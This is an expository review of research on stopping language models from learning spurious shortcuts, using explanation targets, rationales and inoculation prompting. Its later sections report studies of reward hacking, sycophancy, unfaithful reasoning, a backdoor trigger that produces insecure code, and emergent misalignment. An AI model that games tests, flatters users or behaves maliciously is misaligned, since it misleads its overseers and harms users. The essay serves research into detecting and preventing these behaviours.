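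The explanations also continued throughout training, unlike the early protection in Park and colleagues' experiments, which may have helped the preference last.

Several controls tested whether any additional prediction task would have worked as well:

- Sentences chosen at random, with no connection to the room, gave no benefit.
- Sentences about the right room that ignored what the agent was doing led to slower learning.
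- Reconstructing the whole image required the network to predict far more information, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the task.
- Separate practice at finding objects by a named property, such as "red", did not help much.
- Explanations given as inputs did not help either. They also made explanations less useful as targets, presumably because the agent could copy the sentence from input to output.

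These controls used the basic task and, in some cases, a harder one, so they show what helped agents learn a task but not what made them choose one confounded feature over another. The best control for that choice is the comparison in the table, which changed only the feature named in the explanation and kept the amount of explanation similar.

In the harder task, the relevant feature changed from one episode to the next, and the agent had to discover it by experiment. During three practice trials, it could alter the colour, shape or texture of one object and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. A fourth trial separated the three features. Agents trained to predict explanations that named the relevant feature solved 90.5% of the difficult version, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without explanations. The agents trained with explanations had learned how to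 find the relevant feature rather than to always prefer the same one.

### Explanations as inputs

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, argued for using explanations as inputs, partly because earlier studies had found no improvement in task performance from using them as targets. But new examples have no written explanations at test time, and an explanation written for a particular example can give away its label. Their method therefore searched for relevant explanations of other training examples and added those to the input.

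They tested it on an artificial task in which the network had to compare how often certain numbers appeared in a sequence. One sequence began with 962 and 1, followed by 18 more numbers. The 962 was an index that stood for two pairs of numbers, 80 and 40, and 17 and 27. The 1 meant that only the first pair mattered, and the label was also 1 because the sequence contained more 80s than 40s. If the second number had been 2, the label would have depended on whether there were more 17s than 27s.

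The explanation for this sequence was the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which also applied to the nine other training sequences with the same index. After training on 5,000 sequences, RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored below 65% without explanations and above 98% with retrieved explanations. When trained on ten times as many sequences without explanations, it scored only 87%.

In this task, the pair that determines the label is the core feature and the other pair is the spurious one. Hase and Bansal varied how often the two comparisons agreed in the training data, but kept them unrelated in the test data. They also compared the full explanation with a shorter one that named only the core pair. In this experiment the network always received the right explanation, so a poor search could not affect the result.

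| Explanation | Comparisons unrelated in training | Comparisons always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | Above 99% | No more than about 75% |
| Core pair only | About 75% | About 75% |

*Accuracy on test sequences in which the two comparisons are unrelated.*

The shorter explanation failed under both conditions, although it seems more helpful to a person because it names exactly the numbers to count. The full explanation worked as long as the two comparisons sometimes disagreed in training, even if they were correlated.

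### Where the 75% comes from

Hase and Bansal suggest that the unsuccessful networks answered 1 whenever *either* comparison favoured 1. In the test, the two comparisons agree half the time, and this rule is then always right. When they disagree, the rule always answers 1, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The rule "is favourable or mentions breakfast" also scores 75% when all four kinds of hotel review are equally common, but so do other rules. For example, a network that always compares the first pair is right on the half of the sequences where that pair matters, and on half of the rest by chance. The score therefore shows that the network was not reliably selecting the core pair, but not which rule it used.

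When the comparisons always agreed in training, the "either" rule made no errors. The explanation available to the network identified the relevant pair, and therefore the core feature, but training did not reward a network that had learned this rule for using that information.

This cannot explain why the shorter explanation also failed when the comparisons were unrelated. In that case, the "either" rule would be wrong on a quarter of the training sequences, so a network could reduce its errors by using the explanation. Hase and Bansal think the network could not interpret the extra numbers. Apart from a marker that separates them, the two numbers look like a continuation of the list. The full explanation also repeats the index from the start of the sequence, which may have made it easier to recognise as something different, though this is speculation.

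Another experiment supports the idea that the problem was interpreting the explanation. Hase and Bansal added 5 to every number in the full explanation, which kept the information the same but required the network to learn how to decode it. The network did poorly with few training examples but learned to use the altered explanation when it had more.

Both studies included features that always agreed in training. Explanations used as training targets steered the agents' choices, but explanations used as inputs did not separate the two comparisons. This is consistent with the difference in training signal, although the networks and tasks also differed in many other ways. Retrieval also did not significantly improve accuracy on any of three existing language datasets. On one of them, doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, more than retrieval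 did at any size tested.

### Rationales in language models

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters. The models learned either to classify the sentence pairs in SNLI or to answer commonsense questions, and to write an explanation with each label. Each model wrote the label before the explanation, so the explanation could influence the label only by changing the weights during training.

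Ross and colleagues measured reliance on spurious features by testing the models on "hard" examples, in which words that correlated with the labels pointed to the wrong answer. They found these words using Gardner and colleagues' method. With 1,000 training examples from SNLI, rationales raised the accuracy of one model, BART-large, on hard examples from 73.8% to 75.9%. Using rationales shuffled among the examples lowered it to 71.3%, although the uncertainty was large.

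The effect also depended on what the rationales explained. On the commonsense questions, rationales for why the right answer was right raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.2 percentage points. Rationales for why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. This second kind was longer, but it still lowered accuracy when Ross and colleagues cut the rationales to the maximum length of the helpful ones.

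With larger training sets, the benefit often reversed, and rationales made most models perform worse on the hard SNLI examples, although BART-large was an exception. Larger models within each family generally benefited more. These results suggest that explanations can reduce reliance on shortcuts when data are scarce, but the gains were small and did not carry over reliably to larger datasets.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned a larger model, Mistral-7B, to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Adding explanations to the training targets improved results in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating task. Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words to test how much their meaning mattered.

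| Text after the rating | Average error | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 20% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

*Squared error in ratings of naturalness, averaged here over Shah and colleagues' seven test sets.*

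Nearly half the improvement remained when the words came from the explanations but had no meaningful order or connection to the rating. Shah and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which is anything that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training set. The rest depended on the connection to the rating or on the explanation as a whole.

The random words helped in Shah and colleagues' experiment, whereas irrelevant sentences did not help Lampinen and colleagues' agents and shuffled rationales mostly hurt Ross and colleagues' models, but the experiments measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured rating error and did not plant a spurious feature, so a lower error does not show that the model relied less on shortcuts. They cite Ludan and colleagues (2023) for evidence that training with explanations makes models more robust to spurious correlations.

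Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that rationales sometimes made a model perform worse and sometimes made it more reliable, depending on the difficulty of the task.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers train a model on such reasoning, the model learns to write the explanation, which then becomes part of the input it uses to produce the answer. The explanation can therefore affect the answer more directly than when it comes after the label. But the question is still part of the input, so the model can still rely on a shortcut in it.

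*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a simple case. Small arithmetic problems had an intermediate step:

(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

Here d is a − b, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd. The study treated multiplication by 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut feature. Throughout training, models relied more on skipping the intermediate step when one of these numbers appeared. The written step was still part of the training target, but models depended on it less to reach the answer.

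Reinforcement learning can weaken the connection further. If the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning that reaches it through a shortcut receives the same reward as the intended reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports an example in which a model was trained with reinforcement learning on questions about what characters in a story believe, using a dataset with shortcuts. A language model judge rated the logical consistency of the model's written reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after. The score for faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The paper attributes the high faithfulness score to the model having no need to invent facts when it can use a shortcut, so the increase does not show that the reasoning improved.

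### When an explanation helps

An explanation given as an input can help only if the model can interpret it. Hase and Bansal expected pretraining to supply this ability, and a pretrained model should be able to use plain English more easily than the lists of numbers they used. An explanation given as a prediction target requires less prior knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned what the words in the explanations referred to by predicting them many times.

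The explanation also has to bear on the features that are confounded. Suppose every favourable hotel review has the target "because the tone is positive". A network that starts from random weights and detects only breakfast can produce this sentence perfectly, because it always accompanies the label. "Because the guest praises the staff" is only slightly better, since the network can find the word "staff" and still infer the praise from breakfast. To complete "because the guest calls the room spotless", it has to identify the word that expresses approval. If four such words are equally common and unrelated to breakfast, a network that detects only breakfast has an average loss of at least ln 4 ≈ 1.4 on that word. (A pretrained model might benefit even from the repeated sentence.)

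Rationales that do not support the answer can harm the model trained on them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on reasoning written by larger ones. They argue that poor rationales lead the small model to connect questions directly with answers. Their method gives more weight to examples whose rationales better support the correct answer, and they report good results on both familiar and new kinds of problems.

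Finally, training has to reward the model for using the explanation. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes finding examples that fail to do this and reducing their influence on training. In such an example, the gradient is concentrated on the final answer instead of the reasoning, and it points in a different direction from the gradient on a separate set of validation problems.

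A developer can also test the finished model by removing the shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses this test to define shortcut reasoning in models trained with hints in their questions or with a flawed automatic checker. The paper counts reasoning as a shortcut if the model's answer passes with the hint but fails without it, however plausible the written steps look. With a flawed checker, the reasoning is a shortcut if the answer passes that checker but fails a sound one.

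## Describing the spurious correlation in the training prompt

A developer can also describe the whole dataset in one sentence, such as "Reviews that mention breakfast are more favourable than other reviews," and put it in every training prompt. If the developer removes the sentence before anyone uses the model, the method is called inoculation prompting. If the sentence is enough to make the model follow the shortcut, the model already assigns high probability to the training answers, so training changes the weights less. Without the sentence, the model should then rely on the shortcut about as little as it did before training.

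Two teams tested this idea separately and published in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested spurious features more directly, using restaurant reviews.

### Reviews that mention ambiance

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions, to score the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. The prompt also listed the topics that the review mentioned, such as "food, service". They filtered the training set so that every review tagged with ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Listing the topics made this correlation easier to find. They reversed the correlation in the test set, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Their accuracy measure gave the five scores equal weight, and they averaged it over at least ten training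 runs.

Ambiance could not fully replace tone in this training set, because it indicated only which part of the scale a score came from. The best rule based on ambiance alone would give one score to all the reviews that mention it and another to the rest. It would get two of the five scores right, for an accuracy of 40%. To do better, the model had to use other information in the review. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses the correlation with only positive and negative labels, so either feature fits every example, as in the hotel reviews.

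Wichers and colleagues tried six inoculation prompts, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." On the reversed test, models trained with one of these prompts did much better than both the original model and a model trained without one. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

Even the worst of the six did substantially better than a warning, given only at test time, that scores ran from 0 to 4 regardless of category. The warning made little difference after ordinary training, when the model had already learned the shortcut, but it slightly improved most of the inoculated models.

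As a control, the researchers made the same claim about food or shoe size instead of ambiance. These prompts worked much worse, even though the training and test prompts still differed. The benefit therefore came mainly from naming the right feature, rather than from the difference between prompts.

In another version, food was the spurious feature and the prompts had no topic tags, so the model had to notice mentions of food in the reviews. Inoculation again did significantly better than all the baselines. Because a developer might suspect a correlation that doesn't exist, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on reviews without one and found no significant loss of accuracy.

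The wording also mattered. Telling the model that reviews with the ambiance category *have* higher sentiment worked better than ordering it to *give* them higher sentiment. Calling ambiance a category also worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". The prompt with exact score ranges described the filtered data most accurately, but it did slightly worse than the simple comparison. These rankings come from six prompts and one model, so they are weak evidence for any general rule about wording.

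### How much protection to expect

Wichers and colleagues proposed a formula for the effect of an inoculation prompt. Suppose a trait, such as reliance on ambiance, ranges from 0 to 100. Before training, its level is b without the prompt and e with it. The training answers show the trait at level t, and after training its level is a when the prompt is absent.

The first assumption is that training succeeds completely. With the prompt present, the trait ends at t, so training has changed it by t − e. The second assumption is that the trait changes by a fixed fraction k of that amount when the prompt is absent:

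a − b = k(t − e)

The prompt helps by raising e, which leaves a smaller gap for training to close. If k is 0.9, the trained level is 90 and the starting level is 10, the formula gives these results:

| Level the prompt elicits before training | Gap left for training | Change without the prompt | Final level without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | +72 | 82 |
| 70 | 20 | +18 | 28 |
| 95 | −5 | −4.5 | 5.5 |

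Ordinary training would end at 90, because the model would use the same kind of prompt in training and at test time. The prompt in the first row does not raise the trait above its starting level, so the small drop from 90 to 82 comes only from the change of prompt between training and testing. In the last row, the prompt elicits more of the trait than the training answers contain, so training reduces the trait and leaves it below its starting level.

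The formula also applies to traits that the developer wants, so a good inoculation prompt has to elicit the unwanted trait without eliciting the wanted one. Wichers and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers that combined two traits. When the answers were brief and playful, a training prompt that asked for brevity left the model's later answers with almost no brevity but almost all of the playfulness. When the answers were playful and empathetic, a prompt that asked for playfulness blocked both traits. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had partly elicited the empathy that the model was supposed to learn.

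They also measured k for eight traits under each of four combinations of training answers and prompt. All 32 values were close to 1, and they fell slightly when the effect was large. This supports the second assumption, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-4.1 mini had written the training answers in response to similar prompts, so the prompts could certainly elicit the traits, and the same model also rated the results.

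### Choosing a prompt before training

If the formula holds, a developer can choose among prompts without training a model for each one, by measuring how strongly each prompt elicits the unwanted trait from the original model and picking the strongest. For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues measured this strength as the original model's accuracy when the correlation matched the training data minus its accuracy when the correlation was reversed. They then correlated this difference with accuracy after inoculated training, and did the same for three other tasks.

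| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Relying on ambiance | 0.90 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |
| Programming problems | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.60 for the programming task. The comparisons included neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither elicited the behaviour nor protected against it. Part of each correlation therefore reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, which makes the 0.90 correlation a less useful guide to choosing among relevant ones.

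Some prompts also worked even though they didn't elicit the behaviour before training. In the programming task, no prompt made the original Qwen 2 7B write code that passed only the visible test, yet all the inoculation prompts protected it better than a test-time instruction did. The formula would predict almost no protection from such prompts (first row of the table). Qwen 2 7B was a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, but it could learn to follow them from the same fine-tuning data. The prompts may therefore have begun to elicit the behaviour partway through training, which the formula would miss because it uses elicitation measured only at the start.

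Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three cases in which prompts could not reliably elicit the unwanted trait. One was a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on. They trained a model on French text in this cipher, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. The original model could not use the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit it and failed to stop the model from learning it. Prompts also failed to protect against hate speech, which the original model refused to write. In the third case, a base model that followed instructions unreliably, prompts were among the weakest methods.

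The researchers replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and succeeded in all three cases. They first trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They then held it fixed while they trained a second adapter on the main data, and removed the first before testing. The first adapter served the same purpose as a prompt but contained no statement. The method therefore seems to require a temporary source of the trait during training, and a sentence is one way to provide it.

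Results on newer models are less clear-cut. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the programming task on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Its version of ordinary inoculation also mixed in clean examples, in which the model wrote correct code under other prompts.

| Model | Before training, when asked to hard-code | After ordinary training, unasked | After inoculated training, unasked |
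|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 96.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.9% | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 40.1% | 87.1% | 5.7% |

*How often each model wrote code that merely returned the expected test result.*

The request elicited three times as much hard-coding from Gemma as from Qwen, but both models ended at about 5%. With k at 0.9, the formula predicts that Qwen's rate would rise by 0.9 × (96.3 − 31.5), or about 58 percentage points. The clean examples may explain the gap, since they directly trained the model to write correct code when the inoculation prompt was absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) isolates part of this effect. Giving clean examples a neutral prompt instead of the inoculation prompt reduced the unwanted trait on average across six tasks, even though clean examples made up only 5% of the data.

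In preliminary experiments on programming and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes became less protective with more training steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. The formula has no term for this because it assumes that training has finished.

### One word in a mathematics prompt

The weakest of the four tasks concerned sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on conversations in which the user always proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and then work it out. The researchers wanted it to learn the arithmetic without learning to agree with wrong answers.

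Most prompts stating that the user's solution was correct reduced this agreement, as did "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made that prompt much less effective. Prompts that asked the model to say the user was correct also did poorly.

Other prompts asked the model to praise the user. Most of these reduced praise but left agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. The protection was specific to the behaviour the prompt described, even though praise and agreement had appeared together in the training answers.

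Elicitation does not explain these differences, because three prompts drew out a lot of sycophancy from the original model and still protected poorly. Stating that the solution is correct may give a true reason for the agreement in the training data, whereas ordering the model to say so gives a different reason. That would fit the restaurant reviews, where a description also worked better than an order. But "Behave as if" is an order too, and in the Reddit task, a direct request for a very mean and disrespectful reply worked better than milder requests. On this evidence, descriptions do not generally work better than orders.

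Africa and Holmes also found sycophancy hard to remove. With their version of ordinary inoculation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 29.8% to 17.7% in Qwen and only from 14.9% to 14.7% in OLMo. The same method nearly eliminated unrequested hard-coding in both models.

### Spanish and capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) named the method in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on two traits that always appeared together. They rewrote the answers to primary-school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also showed both traits in ordinary conversations about other subjects.

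They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish." in every prompt and removed the sentence for testing. The model now answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals. When they instead told the model in the training prompts that it always capitalised its responses, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were identical in both cases and all contained both traits, so the added sentence alone determined which trait carried over to new conversations.

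A sentence repeated in every example could have this effect only because pretraining had already linked the word "Spanish" with Spanish text. Because of that link, the sentence made one part of each training answer easier to predict than the other.

The method separated the traits better in some tests than in others. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and counted answers that had one trait without the other.

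| Sentence in the training prompt | English in capitals, ordinary prompt | Spanish without capitals, ordinary prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise" | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait mentioned | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The sentence about capitals worked almost perfectly with either test prompt. After training with the sentence about Spanish, the model answered in capitalised English only about a third of the time with the ordinary prompt, but three-quarters of the time when the researchers also asked it to be concise. The sentence about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less well, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

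They tracked the process during training with ten questions that have one-word answers, such as the common word for H₂O. When they inoculated against Spanish, the probability of "WATER" quickly rose to nearly 1, while the probability of "Agua" soon stopped rising. The Spanish trait therefore stayed weak throughout training, rather than becoming strong and then disappearing when the prompt was removed.

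A further experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples came with a sentence about speaking Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. The sentence acted like a tag that separated one half of the data from the other.

### Alice and Bob

"You always speak in Spanish" could work because of its ordinary meaning or because of something else the model associates with those words. Tan and colleagues tested whether an association they created themselves would be enough. In the first stage, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They also included ordinary English answers with an ordinary prompt.

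In the second stage, every answer was in capitalised Spanish, and every prompt named either Alice or Bob. If the new associations worked like plain descriptions, naming Alice should make the model learn Spanish but not capitals, while naming Bob should do the opposite.

Both names shifted learning in the expected direction, but only Bob worked about as well as the plain sentence. Training with Alice made the Spanish answers without capitals more likely, but the model did not adopt them. Their average log-probability levelled off at around −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

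The Bob result shows that a prompt can inoculate through an association learned shortly beforehand, even when its words do not mention the trait, but the Alice result shows that such an association does not reliably produce the full effect. The formula would predict weak protection if "You are Alice." elicited capitals weakly, but the model had just been trained to answer in capitals under that prompt. The capitals may also have been tied to English, because Alice's answers in the first stage were not in Spanish.

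A second version avoided that mismatch. Tan and colleagues first trained the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. They then trained it on German answers alone, using one of three prompts, and tested which language it used as Bob.

| First stage | Prompt during the German training | Language as Bob afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
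| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice." | German |

With the ordinary prompt, Bob began speaking German instead of Spanish. Naming Alice in the prompt prevented this as effectively as mentioning German did, but only if the model had already learned that Alice spoke German. In that case, the second stage gave the model almost nothing new to learn. This explains why naming Alice worked so well, but it also makes the test easier than the one with capitals, where each answer combined a familiar trait with an unexpected one.

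### How closely this resembles blocking

The German experiment has nearly the same design as Kamin's rat experiment. Alice corresponds to the noise, and the rest of the prompt corresponds to the light. The model that skipped the first stage corresponds to Kamin's comparison group.

The inoculation formula also follows from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which all the cues present share one prediction error. Treat the inoculation prompt as one cue and everything else that the model reads as a second cue, called the context. Before training, the context has strength b and the prompt adds e − b, so together they predict e. The error is t − e, and the two cues divide it in proportion to their learning rates. The context therefore gains

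[α_context / (α_context + α_prompt)] × (t − e)

This is Wichers and colleagues' formula, with k as the context's share of the correction. When k is 0.9, the context receives nine times as much of the correction as the prompt. In the earlier example with a prompt that elicits 70, the error is 20. The context rises by 18, from 10 to 28, and the prompt rises by 2, from 60 to 62, for a total of 90. If the prompt had elicited 90 from the start, there would have been no error and the context's value would not have changed, which is complete blocking.

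The same calculation shows that the trait is still at 90 whenever the prompt is present. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similar prompts can also bring an inoculated behaviour back.

Language model training has a comparable error term, although the model does not have a single number for each cue. When the model assigns probability p to the next word of a training answer, the push to make that word more likely is proportional to 1 − p. If the inoculation prompt raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Wichers and colleagues describe this as removing the pressure to learn the behaviour, and Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that inoculated examples are less surprising.

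Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, worked out a version for training that rewards preferred answers. The ideal result of such training multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by a factor that increases with its reward. If preferred answers often show an unwanted trait, the reward includes a bonus for that trait. A suitable prompt P has already raised the probability of such answers:

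log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c(x, y)

Here, π₀ is the original model's probability for answer y to question x, c scores how strongly the answer shows the trait, and λ is the strength of the prompt's effect. If the increase from the prompt matches the reward's bonus for the trait, the model only has to learn the remaining differences between good and bad answers during training. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away the trait. Their derivation assumes that the traits are statistically independent, but playfulness and empathy were not.

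They also tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B after adding one of five traits, such as overconfidence or formality, to 5% of its training prompts. Inoculation generally reduced the trait, though the size of the reduction varied by trait.

Blocking is a much weaker analogy for the restaurant reviews. Every training prompt contained the same sentence about ambiance, so the sentence could not by itself predict which reviews had high scores. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it would add the same amount to every prediction. The sentence can help only if the model combines it with the ambiance tag, so that a review has a higher predicted score when both are present. This combination can then compete with the tag alone. A pretrained language model can form such combinations as it processes the prompt, but the Rescorla–Wagner rule includes them only if someone adds them as separate cues.

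A second difference concerns the core feature, tone. In ordinary blocking, once the first cue predicts something, the learner stops learning to predict it from any other cue, so an effective prompt should block tone as well as ambiance. The restaurant reviews partly avoided this problem because ambiance did not distinguish a 3 from a 4, or a 0 from a 2, so the model still had to learn those distinctions from tone. With the hotel reviews, a fully effective prompt about breakfast would predict every label and leave no error to learn from. That would suit a language model that can already judge tone, since it would mostly stay unchanged, but it would not teach tone to a model that can't.

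The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also only one account of learning in people. In *Theory protection*, Spicer, Mitchell and colleagues consider an alternative in which people attribute a surprising outcome to the cues they are least sure about, which protects their more confident beliefs. In *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*, Wang, Liu and colleagues apply the rule to how language models weigh competing material within a prompt, not to how training changes their weights.

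### A correlation without a causal graph

None of the six prompts about ambiance explained why reviews that mention it had higher scores. A pleasant room might make guests enjoy the meal, guests who enjoyed the meal might be more likely to write about the room, or someone might have removed all the reviews that broke the pattern, which is what Wichers and colleagues did. The sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" is true in all three cases.

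Waldmann and Holyoak gave the participants in their experiments a story that distinguished causes from effects, and the participants used it to interpret the trials. An inoculation prompt doesn't tell a language model which features are causes and which are effects. Taken literally, the prompt about ambiance even makes the spurious feature seem more useful. The method relies on the model following that suggestion during training, so that when the developer later removes the sentence, its effect goes too.

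One of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggests that a training prompt can stop a model from picking up a preference even when the prompt states the opposite preference. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained another copy on those lists. The trained copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues concluded that the word "owl" mattered more than the meaning of the sentence. They regard these results as preliminary, and learning from lists of numbers is an unusual case.

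In another experiment, the stated relation did matter. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on code that was insecure whenever the user's message contained a particular string of symbols and secure otherwise. After training, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the string was present. This effect was much weaker when the training prompts said that the model had an unusual behaviour *only* when the user's message contained an unusual token, even though they identified neither the string nor the behaviour. Prompts that mentioned unusual or malicious behaviour but left out the condition worked much less well. The useful information was that the behaviour depended on the token, which is closer to an arrow in a causal graph than a general description is, though it is still compatible with several graphs.

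Neither team tested the effect of causal content, which would require prompts that describe the same correlation but give different reasons for it. One training prompt could say that ambiance raises a reviewer's opinion, and another that the reviews were selected so that ambiance and high scores occur together. The researchers would also need to check that both prompts elicited the shortcut equally before training, because otherwise the formula alone would predict a difference.

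## Framing that changes what a demonstrated behaviour implies

A training answer is also evidence about the kind of assistant that would write it. Suppose a user asks for a login page and receives code with a hidden security flaw. That answer could come from an assistant that writes bad code or from one that wants to harm its users. A thousand such examples would not determine which of the two the model should become, just as the hotel reviews could not separate tone from breakfast.

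Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

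They then kept the answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. Tan and colleagues later found that models trained this way still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The educational request limited how far the behaviour spread but did not prevent the model from learning it. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the wider problem, so that it appears only when certain triggers are present in the context.

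### One sentence about malice

Tan and colleagues added a much blunter statement, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to every training prompt in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. The first was the insecure code. The second contained reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work well. The third contained harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

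After training, they removed the sentence and asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Another language model rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and they counted any coherent answer scoring below 50 as misaligned. Training with the sentence about malice almost eliminated misaligned answers in all three cases and greatly reduced them in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

The models still learned the narrow behaviours. Without the training prompt, they wrote insecure code, gamed simple scoring rules and expressed unpopular tastes. On more realistic programming problems, however, the reward-hacking model was much less likely to write code that worked only for the listed tests.

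For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues also compared prompts to see which part of the statement mattered.

| Content of the training prompt | Prevented emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, often with a subtle error, and is harmless outside code | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, which users often request, and is harmless outside code | No |
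| A meaningless string of symbols | No |

The third prompt was a placebo. It closely matched the second in length and form and contained the same assurance about behaviour outside code, but did not mention the error. Neither the assurance nor an extra prompt was enough.

The statement also had to fit the whole dataset. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, only half of the 12,000 examples contained the trigger string and insecure code, and the plain sentence about malice gave much less protection than one that tied the malice to an unusual token.

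One explanation raised in the online discussion of the two inoculation papers is that the plain sentence was false of half the examples. But Wichers reported there that a request to cheat had worked well on programming data when it accompanied every solution and only half of them cheated. The trigger may account for the difference, since Wichers's data had no such marker. The trigger perfectly predicts which examples contain insecure code, which a sentence that appears in every prompt cannot do. The model can therefore still learn to connect the trigger with malice, unless the sentence already makes that connection.

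### Explaining away the malice

Tan and colleagues suggest that the training data imply malign intent, which moves the model away from its usual helpful character. On this view, a prompt that mentions malice accounts for that intent, so the model's general character does not need to change.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Let M mean that the assistant is malicious in general, and let D be an answer with a hidden security flaw. By Bayes' rule, each such answer changes the odds of M to

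P(M | D) / P(not M | D) = [P(D | M) / P(D | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

Suppose that, after an ordinary request, a malicious assistant hides a flaw in its code half the time and a helpful one introduces a flaw by mistake 2% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. If the odds of malice start at 1 to 1,000, one flawed example raises them to 25 to 1,000, and three raise them to 15,625 to 1,000, or almost 16 to 1. If the user instead asks for insecure code to show a class, and either assistant would comply 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples follow.

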